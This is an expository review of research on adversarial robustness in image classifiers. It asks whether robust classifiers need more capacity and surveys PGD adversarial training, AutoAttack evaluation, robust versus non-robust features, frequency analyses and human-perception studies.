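# Model Capacity and Robust Features: Does a Robust Classifier Need to Be Larger?

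## Classifiers, small perturbations and the meaning of capacity

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep classifying an input correctly after someone has deliberately made a small change to it. A neural network that labels nearly every test photograph correctly will usually mislabel the same photographs after an attacker shifts their pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice. Researchers can train networks that resist such changes better, and the most resistant ones are very large. They disagree about whether a robust classifier needs more capacity than an ordinary one. Capacity means, roughly, how complex a function the model can represent.

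One answer is that moderate capacity is enough. Ordinary classifiers rely partly on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on unmodified images but that a small change can erase or reverse. On this view, an ideal classifier would ignore them and need only enough capacity for robust features, the patterns that survive every small change. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) is an early source of this idea. It proves that, under certain conditions, a classifier that uses features the task does not require remains vulnerable to attack, no matter how accurate training makes it.

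The opposing answer is that robustness requires a more complex function and so a larger model. A robust classifier has to separate whole neighbourhoods around images, not just the images themselves, which can require a far more intricate boundary. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) took this position. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lends it support with experiments in which larger networks could robustly learn some training images that smaller networks, trained the same way, could not.

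### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class labels. Most of the experiments in this literature use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. Each picture is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel). The network turns that list into ten scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are its numerical weights, to lower a loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores badly.

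Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. Take an image $x$ that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$, and write $g_k$ for its score for class $k$. A second valid image $z$ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad \|z - x\|_p \leq \varepsilon.$$

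The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. It limits the total change, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The two budgets are not interchangeable, because a perturbation that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, while the customary ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

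A budget is meant to keep changes too small to alter what the picture shows, but a budget of 8/255 does not always do so. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people images altered within this budget to fool the team's best network. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy on such images levels off near 90%, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fit their original label. A classifier that scored 100% at this budget would therefore be agreeing with labels that people would reject.

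Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, an ordinarily trained network has 94.78% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.0% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255. The leading entry as of April 2026 has 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

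That top entry is somewhat better than the typical robust model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged the 98 robust models that the leaderboard lists for this budget and found a mean standard accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best ordinary classifier at the time scored 99.5% on unmodified images, 12.01 points above the robust models' mean. Part of that gap comes from comparing different architectures. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design, the robust models lost an average of 7.59 points of standard accuracy.

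*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) offers an influential explanation for why such a small change can have such a large effect. It argues that non-robust features carry useful signal, and that ordinary training leads networks to use them even when robust features are available.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Standard training minimises the average loss on the images as they come. Mądry and colleagues proposed to minimise the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause:

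$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, $(x,y)$ for an image and its label drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, δ for the perturbation and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem: with the parameters fixed, it looks for the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss on a particular image. The outer minimisation is the trainer's problem, which is to change the parameters so that the average of these worst losses falls. The two steps have to alternate, because after the parameters change, the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones. If the average fell nearly to zero, almost no image would have an allowed perturbation that fools the network, whatever search method an attacker used.

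Neither half is easy. The inner problem has many separate peaks, and finding the highest one exactly is out of reach for networks of any size. Adversarial training settles for an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows for an ℓ∞ budget:

1. Start from the image plus a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign gives, for each value, the direction that raises the loss.
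3. Move every value by a small fixed step in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed further than ε from the original or outside the valid range of colours. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times.

(The name is slightly confusing, since the attack climbs the loss. It descends on the negative of it.)

To train on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues perturbed each image in 7 steps of size 2, with a limit of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and then updated the parameters as if the perturbed image were the training example. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the perturbation that maximizes it. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

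Their reason for trusting PGD was also empirical. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and the runs reached many different local maxima with nearly equal loss. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, with the ten-step attack that has since become common, one iteration of adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

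### Why the attack has to be strong

An attack that fails on an image does not prove that the classifier is robust there, since a better attack might succeed. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, with 87.3% standard accuracy, had 56.1% accuracy against a single gradient step, 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD.

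PGD itself can fail badly. Croce and Hein traced the failures partly to its fixed step size and partly to cross-entropy, the loss it usually maximizes. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow even if adversarial examples lie close by. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of its decisions.

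Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One tries to increase the cross-entropy, and the other a loss that doesn't change when the network's output scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses the output scores but no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with no random component, and for all but one it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One CIFAR-10 defence had a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%. The cross-entropy attack alone gave 89.48%, but two of the other attacks brought it to zero. The robust accuracy of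 the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

AutoAttack is a minimum standard, and it too can overestimate robustness. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added an operator to an already trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. They reported a record AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10, up from 73.71%. RobustBench now lists the model at 73.10%, below that starting point, after an attack that computes gradients using a smooth approximation of the parts of the network that are hard to differentiate. Bunzel still gives 75.28% as the best result in the field.

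Instead of attacking a classifier, researchers can try to prove, for each image, that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. These certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. One small convolutional network on RobustBench has a certified robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two, but its standard accuracy is only 44.73%. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that provable defences were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. Comparisons between large and small robust models therefore rest mostly on attacks, and a difference of a point or two between models tested with different attacks deserves little weight.

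### Four things called capacity

Capacity matters here because, for a fixed budget and dataset, the lowest value the min-max objective can reach depends on the architecture. But the word "capacity" has at least four meanings, and people on both sides of the argument switch between them.

**Parameter count** is the easiest measure of capacity to report. WideResNets, the family of image networks that dominates the leaderboard, are named for their depth and widening factor. Those that Bartoldson and colleagues trained range from 6 million parameters (depth 28, width 4) to 316 million (depth 82, width 16). Parameter counts are comparable within a family but much less so across families, because two networks with the same number of parameters can compute quite different sets of functions.

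An architecture's **representational capacity** is the set of functions it can express under some setting of its parameters, whether or not any training method would find that setting. A classical measure of it is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that these functions can label in every possible way.

**Effective capacity** takes the training procedure into account. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, define it as the set of functions that a given learning algorithm, meaning the architecture and its training recipe, can reach on at least one dataset. Longer training can enlarge it without adding parameters. One way to probe it is to replace the true labels with random ones and see whether training still succeeds. Training did succeed for several standard architectures in *Understanding deep learning requires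 rethinking generalization* (2016), so ordinary training can reach functions complex enough to memorise random labels.

Adversarial training may use a different part of the same architecture than ordinary training does. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports signs of this. The internal features of robust networks were more redundant than those of ordinary networks, which its discussion interprets as reduced effective capacity. Yet retraining the final layer on unmodified images revealed predictive combinations of features that the robust classifier had not been using. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a network lacks capacity or is not using much of what it has.

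Finally, the **size that training needs** is the size of the smallest network with which a particular procedure finds a good solution to a particular task. Mądry and colleagues observed that PGD training made their smallest networks predict one fixed class for every image, although standard training of the same networks gave accurate classifiers. This is good evidence that those networks were too small for PGD training, but it doesn't show whether some setting of their parameters would have been robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, raises the possibility that gradient-based adversarial training might miss robust networks that exist.

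A toy problem from the same paper shows how much these meanings can differ. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of $n$ numbers, each of which independently equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ otherwise. A linear classifier that takes the sign of their sum is very accurate when $n$ is large. With $n$ = 100,000, the sum is on average 2,000 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of about 316, so errors almost never occur.

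An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/2 can change each number by up to 1/2. Random noise of that size mostly cancels out in the sum, but the attacker can push every number in the same direction and move the total by 50,000. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier, whatever its weights, misclassifies at least some constant share of attacked inputs, however large $n$ becomes.

The classifier can be made robust by rounding each number to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding. A change of at most 1/2 cannot flip a rounded value, so the classifier is as accurate under attack as without it. It has the same $n$ weights as the plain sum, all equal to one. Robustness in this problem therefore requires a function that no linear classifier can represent, but it does not require more parameters. Rounding works this well only because the clean inputs take just two values, as Nakkiran points out, and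 no such shortcut exists for photographs.

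## Robust features, non-robust features and fine detail

In Nakkiran's toy problem, the plain sum and the sum of rounded numbers agree on every unmodified input, but an attacker can reverse only the plain sum. A definition of "robust feature" must distinguish between the two. The usual definitions come from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, who adapted an earlier toy model by Tsipras and colleagues.

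They take two classes, with the label $y$ equal to +1 or −1, and call any function $f$ from images to real numbers a feature. It can be as simple as the brightness of one patch or as complicated as a score for how furry an animal looks. Each feature is rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is **ρ-useful**, for some ρ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho.$$

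The product is positive when the feature's sign matches the label, so the formula measures average agreement. If the two classes are equally common, the formula gives the ordinary correlation coefficient, which cannot exceed 1.

A useful feature is **γ-robustly useful**, for some γ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma,$$

where Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the budget allows. The infimum is the lowest agreement an attacker can force on one particular image. The feature is robust if the average of these worst cases is still at least γ.

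A **useful, non-robust feature** is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Its average agreement under attack is therefore negative, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

In the toy problem with 100,000 numbers, the plain sum has a usefulness of about 0.99 after rescaling. An attacker with a budget of 1/2 can reduce this to about −24. The sum of rounded numbers has the same usefulness, and the attacker cannot reduce it.

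Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, uses such pairs to argue that the definition is vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. Every dataset would then have non-robust features, and finding them would reveal nothing about its structure. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is looser than the intuitive idea, since it also admits artificial features that combine a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. They reply that their experiments establish something stronger, because a classifier trained on such artificial features would not work on new images.

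### Training images rebuilt from a robust network

Their first experiment tries to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10:

1. Train a network adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Treat the values in its last layer before the class scores as the features it uses.
2. For each training image, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Adjust the starting image's pixels over 1,000 steps until the network's features for it are close to its features for the original image.
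4. Give the result the original image's label.

Because the starting image is random, any features the robust network does not use should carry no information about the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the standard way. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way, using an ordinary network's features.

| Training images and method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
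|---|---|---|---|
| Original, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from robust network, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from ordinary network, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training can therefore produce some robustness when the training images are suitable, so vulnerability comes partly from the data. But the new network is far less robust than the one whose features were used to make its training images.

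The gap is wider at the usual ℓ∞ budget. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and measured 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network had 61.6%. To find out why, they rebuilt the images, this time from the new network's features. The results resembled the random starting images, as they do when the features come from an ordinary network. The new network apparently still used non-robust features, even though its training images were supposed to contain none. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a dataset does not determine which functions of the pixels a network learns. For the capacity question, this means that cleaning the data doesn't by itself make a network compute robust features.

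### Learning from labels that look wrong

The second experiment tests whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image with 100 steps of PGD, using an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make an ordinary network assign it to a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled the image with that class. In one version the wrong class is always the next one in the list, so an imperceptibly altered picture of a bird is labelled "cat", and the whole training set looks mislabelled to a person.

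A new network trained only on these pictures classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, against 10% for guessing. It scored 16.2% on a test set with all labels shifted by one place. That score would have been high if the network had learned what the pictures visibly show, because it would then have called birds cats. When an adversarially trained network produced the perturbations instead, a network trained on the resulting pictures scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

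In the other version, the wrong class is random, so the visible content is unrelated to the label. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 63.3%. On a subset of ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) grouped into nine broad classes, the two versions gave 64.4% and 87.9%, respectively. A replication by Crawford and colleagues gave similar results on CIFAR-10, 33.4% and 62.0%.

The random version is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small perturbation can slightly strengthen a robust feature of the target class, and with random labels nothing counteracts that signal. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect by training a linear classifier on provably robust features alone. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, so robust features can account for a substantial part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which appears to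 be the ImageNet figure.) The same test on the next-class version gave 6.81%, which is below chance, so leakage doesn't explain that version's result.

A second doubt is that the new network may just be copying the old one, because its labels are the old network's predictions. In their reply to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment in the same discussion as Goh's, Ilyas and colleagues point out that the experiment works even when the two networks have different architectures. Whatever the new network learns from the old one must therefore be in the images and useful to both networks, which is what Ilyas and colleagues mean by a feature.

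The same idea would explain why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools another trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class dataset made with a ResNet-50, a common image network. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

### Adversarial examples that carry no feature

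None of this shows that every adversarial example works through a useful feature, and Nakkiran built some that don't. He trained ten extra networks $f_i$ for the same task and altered each image $x$ to lower the combined loss

$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big].$$

The first term pushes the attacked network $f$ towards the wrong class $t$. The second keeps the ten others on the true class $y$, which rules out patterns that all the networks share. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this attack fooled its target on 98.6% of images but transferred to a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD fooled its target on 99.6% of images and transferred 52.1% of the time.

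He then repeated the relabelling experiment with these images. The new network scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones. It had learned only what the pictures visibly show, so the perturbations contained nothing to learn from. This also counts against the idea that any large set of images labelled by a network is enough to copy that network.

Nakkiran's results with ordinary PGD are less clear-cut than those of Ilyas and colleagues. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, his network scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, it scored 33.2% on the true labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. The network could learn the non-robust features in both cases, but it relied on them more than on the visible content only under the ℓ∞ attack.

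He also built a task in which adversarial examples arise with no non-robust feature in the data. The images are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from about −1 to +1, and a simple linear rule withstands perturbations of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 was still robust after one pass through the training data. Once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the 10,000 examples, wrong labels included, its prediction changed on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to learn a function that changes very steeply between nearby images. Its vulnerability came from using capacity to memorise noise rather than from relying on brittle but predictive patterns.

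Ilyas and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from features, and that fixing "bugs" in the model would not remove those examples. The evidence supports this narrower claim.

How common each kind is depends on the network and the budget. To estimate the proportions, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts. They measured how far the attack moves the copies' average output, as a fraction of the usual difference in output between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the perturbation changed features the copies share, while a value near 0 suggests that it exploited a quirk of the attacked network.

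For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful attacks at 3/255 scored below 0.10, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, the share was still 36.6% at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% only at 32/255. So more than a third of the robust network's failures at the usual budget of 8/255 look like quirks of that network. The 0.10 cut-off is arbitrary, and the measure covers only the examples PGD finds. PGD may miss others, since Nakkiran's attack produced featureless examples at 8/255 almost every time.

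### Whether non-robust features are real

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a pattern can help a classifier without describing the thing pictured. They propose that a real feature should also be useful to systems trained without labels. They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of the images using three label-free tasks: filling in hidden patches, matching altered copies of an image, and removing added noise. They then used a linear classifier on top of each network to measure how much the network had learned about the classes, as a fraction of what the same method learns from the original images.

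On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, ordinary training with labels scored 0.880 on the robust images and 0.645 on the non-robust ones. With the noise-removal method, the scores were 0.861 and 0.141. On CIFAR-10, the lowest scores across the four methods were 0.791 on robust images and 0.307 on non-robust ones. Li and colleagues describe non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training.

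These results show a difference in kind, but they don't refute the original claim. A network that never sees labels gets no benefit from keeping a faint pattern just because it predicts the label. We would therefore expect a pattern that is a small part of the image to score low, even if it reliably predicts the class on new photographs. Ilyas and colleagues require only that a useful feature predict the class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) argues that their account also holds for medical images.

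### Fine detail and high frequency

Fine detail, high spatial frequency and imperceptibility are different properties, and none of them is the same as non-robustness, though non-robust features are often described in all three ways. Fine detail means small structures in the scene, such as whiskers or the weave of a cloth. Spatial frequency is a property of the pixel values. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, in which the low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading and the high frequencies carry sharp edges, fine texture and grain. Imperceptibility depends on the observer, the screen and the viewing time, while non-robustness depends on the function that computes the feature, the data and how large a change the attacker may make.

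A dark whisker against a white wall is fine detail and contains plenty of high frequencies, but anyone can see it, and changing each pixel by 8/255 will not remove it. Suppose instead that the pictures of one class brightened from left to right by 2/255. This change in brightness would have a very low frequency, and hardly anyone would notice it. It would be a useful but non-robust feature, since an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could easily reverse it.

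Ilyas and colleagues analyse a simple case in which frequency plays no part. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of points, and the best ordinary classifier weights each direction in proportion to the distance between the class means divided by the variance. Suppose the first coordinate averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The weights are 1 and 40, and accuracy is about 98.7%. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 can cut accuracy to about 9% by moving points almost entirely along the second coordinate. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would score about 84%, and about 79% against an attacker with the same budget.

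The second coordinate is the more reliable of the two on clean data, but it is non-robust because its class means are only 0.2 apart and the attacker can cross that gap. Ilyas and colleagues prove that robust training in this model acts as if it added variance in every direction, which lowers the weight on coordinates like the second.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that high frequencies make classifiers less robust. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into low- and high-frequency parts. They found that a ResNet-18 classified some test images correctly from the high-frequency part but incorrectly from the low-frequency part, even though a person sees almost nothing in the first and the second looks almost like the original. They argue that a network cannot be both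 accurate and robust on such an image if the perturbation budget is large enough to turn the original into its low-frequency version.

Their own training results limit how much high frequencies can explain. A network trained only on the low-frequency parts, with the narrowest filter, scored 61.67% on ordinary test images. One trained on the matching high-frequency parts scored 20.02%, and those trained on high frequencies at the other cut-offs scored between 9% and 13%, close to chance. These high-frequency networks had fitted at least 93% of their training images, so they memorised high frequencies easily but learned little from them that carried over to whole images.

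*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on several datasets by restricting PGD to chosen frequencies. High-frequency attacks worked best against ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, and adversarial training reversed this pattern. On ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies. Adversarial training made them more robust at all frequencies but did not reverse the pattern.

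In a related test, they deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny-ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. They also report that low-frequency perturbations can be imperceptible in larger images, contrary to what Wang and colleagues had assumed. The belief that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise therefore seems to come largely from work on 32 × 32 pixel images.

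High frequencies do matter on ImageNet in some cases, but not in isolation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one on 50,000 unmodified images. The ordinary network alone was right on 5,002 images, and the robust network alone on 2,140. They argue that non-robust features mislead the ordinary network on those 2,140 images, so these features can cause errors even without an attacker. Filtering out high frequencies corrected the ordinary network's answer on 31.8% of the 2,140.

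They then transplanted the high-frequency part of these images into pictures that both networks classified correctly. The network assigned the hybrid the original wrong class in only 0.17% of random pairs, so the high frequencies rarely mislead it without the shapes from their original image.

The ordinary network scores zero on this group by construction, so any change to the images can only raise its score. Some of the recovery may come from borderline images that the network would classify correctly after almost any change. For example, cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group, but others replaced them, so the group stayed about the same size.

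### What people can see

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out that the definition of an adversarial example does not require the perturbation to be imperceptible. If it did, no adversarial example for people could exist. They tried to make adversarial examples for people using perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, each fitted with a first layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does.

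Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then a burst of random patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed pixels by 32 steps out of 255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. They were large enough to notice, but people with unlimited time still recognised the original object.

The experiment included two controls. In one, the experimenters turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which degrades the picture just as much but should destroy any resemblance to the target class. In the other, the picture showed neither option, so only the perturbation could favour one answer. For instance, they altered an airplane towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs. Elsayed and colleagues report that adversarial perturbations did influence people's choices. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial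 image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report that subtle changes influence people.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reports that people can often tell which label a machine will give an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) disputes this. It finds that agreement between people and machines was weak and varied widely across people and images, and it attributes much of that agreement to people making educated guesses from a short list of options, using colour and other superficial cues. When those factors were controlled, agreement fell to near chance.

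The two sets of findings are compatible. A perturbation can shift people's choices slightly over many brief trials without making anyone see the class that the network predicts. "Imperceptible" is therefore too strong for some adversarial perturbations, but these studies don't show that people rely on non-robust features as much as ordinary networks do.

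## The argument that moderate capacity is enough

If people can recognise objects without relying heavily on non-robust features, a classifier should be able to do so too, and it might need less capacity as a result. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Networks with standard training rely on non-robust patterns.
2. Those patterns take up capacity that robust features could have used.
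3. The classifier we want has no use for non-robust patterns.
4. A network of moderate size can compute the robust features that remain.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several papers argue for parts of it, but none states all four premises. The closest is *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, which argues that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if it uses the same features as a person and no others. It does not address how large a network must be to compute those features.

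Premises 3 and 4 alone would be enough for the conclusion. Premise 2 supports a further claim, that existing networks would already be large enough if they did not waste capacity. The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues give premise 1 good support, although some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network rather than patterns in the data.

### A model in which the robust classifier is simpler

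The clearest case for the argument comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of $d+1$ numbers:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

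The first number is a strong feature that usually equals the label. The others are weak features, independent Gaussian numbers whose mean is shifted slightly towards the label.

Suppose $p$ = 0.95, $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta$ = 0.03. The strong feature is right 95% of the time, while the sign of any one weak feature is right only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03$y$ and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. This mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average has a standard accuracy of about 99.9%.

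Now give an attacker an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06. The attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, which moves the mean of the average from 0.03$y$ to −0.03$y$. The classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same budget can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. The robust classifier needs one weight, and the more accurate one needs 10,000. (Nakkiran constructs tasks of the opposite kind, in which only more complex classifiers are robust.)

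No classifier can have the best of both. Consider an attacked input of class +1 whose strong feature is correct. Its strong feature is +1, and its weak features now have a mean of −0.03. An unmodified input of class −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong looks exactly the same, so any classifier must answer +1 equally often on the two. That answer is right for the attacked input and wrong for the unmodified one. Strong features are right 19 times as often as they are wrong, so each percentage point of error on unmodified inputs buys at most 19 points of robust accuracy. (Inputs whose strong feature is wrong under attack offer a much worse exchange.) In general, a classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

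$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against a budget of $2\eta$ or more. With $p$ = 0.95, a standard accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. At 95% the limit is 95%, which the strong feature alone attains.

This theorem applies to classifiers of any size, trained on any amount of data. So in this model, a robust classifier's lower standard accuracy is not evidence that it lacks capacity.

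Tsipras and colleagues also prove what training produces here for a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to leave a margin between the classes. Their proof assumes slightly stronger weak features than the example above, with $\eta$ at least 4/√$d$ (0.04 for 10,000 features), and $p$ at most 0.975. Minimising the ordinary loss then gives a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1% at a budget of $2\eta$. Minimising the adversarial loss sets the weight of every weak feature to zero, because under attack each weak feature points, on average, to the wrong class, so any weight on it increases the loss.

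### Handwritten fives and sevens

To see whether real images behave like this, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Each classifier had one weight for each of a picture's 784 pixels. The attacker's ℓ∞ budget was large, 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

The standard classifier put weight even on pixels that had almost no correlation with the label, while the adversarially trained one used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold set by the attacker's budget, ε. An attacker can reduce a pixel's average agreement with the label by up to ε, so, roughly, a pixel is worth using only if its agreement is greater than ε.

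On the training images, the standard classifier was right 98.38% of the time without an attack and 13.69% of the time under attack. The adversarially trained classifier scored 94.05% and 76.05%. (Its published test figures must contain a mistake. They put its accuracy at 74.65% under attack and 70.05% without one, which is impossible because the attacker can always leave the image alone.)

Tsipras and colleagues then used standard training on only the pixels most correlated with the label. When they used few pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding more pixels raised its standard accuracy but lowered its robustness, so a smaller model is more robust for this task.

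Distinguishing 5s from 7s is an unusually favourable task, though, because some single pixels are dark in most 5s and bright in most 7s, or the reverse. The robust features are already in the input. In CIFAR-10, no single pixel separates frogs from trucks, so a network has to build robust features out of many pixels.

### The theorem about unnecessary features

*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* reaches a similar conclusion in more abstract terms. It splits a classifier into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of feature values, and a simple rule, such as a linear one, that picks a class from those values. It describes the person who supplies the correct labels in the same way. A classifier is "strong-robust" if it almost always gives the same label to two images that are close in the person's feature space.

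The central theorem concerns classifiers whose output is continuous almost everywhere. Such a classifier is strong-robust exactly when closeness in the person's feature space guarantees closeness in the classifier's own. It follows that one unnecessary feature is enough to ruin strong-robustness. Two images can agree on everything the person looks at and still be far apart along the extra feature, which gives an attacker a direction in which to move. The framework distinguishes four cases:

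| Features the classifier uses | Can it be accurate? | Is it strong-robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the person's | Yes | Yes |
| All of the person's, plus others | Yes | No |
| Only some of the person's | No | Yes |
| Some of the person's, plus others | No | No |

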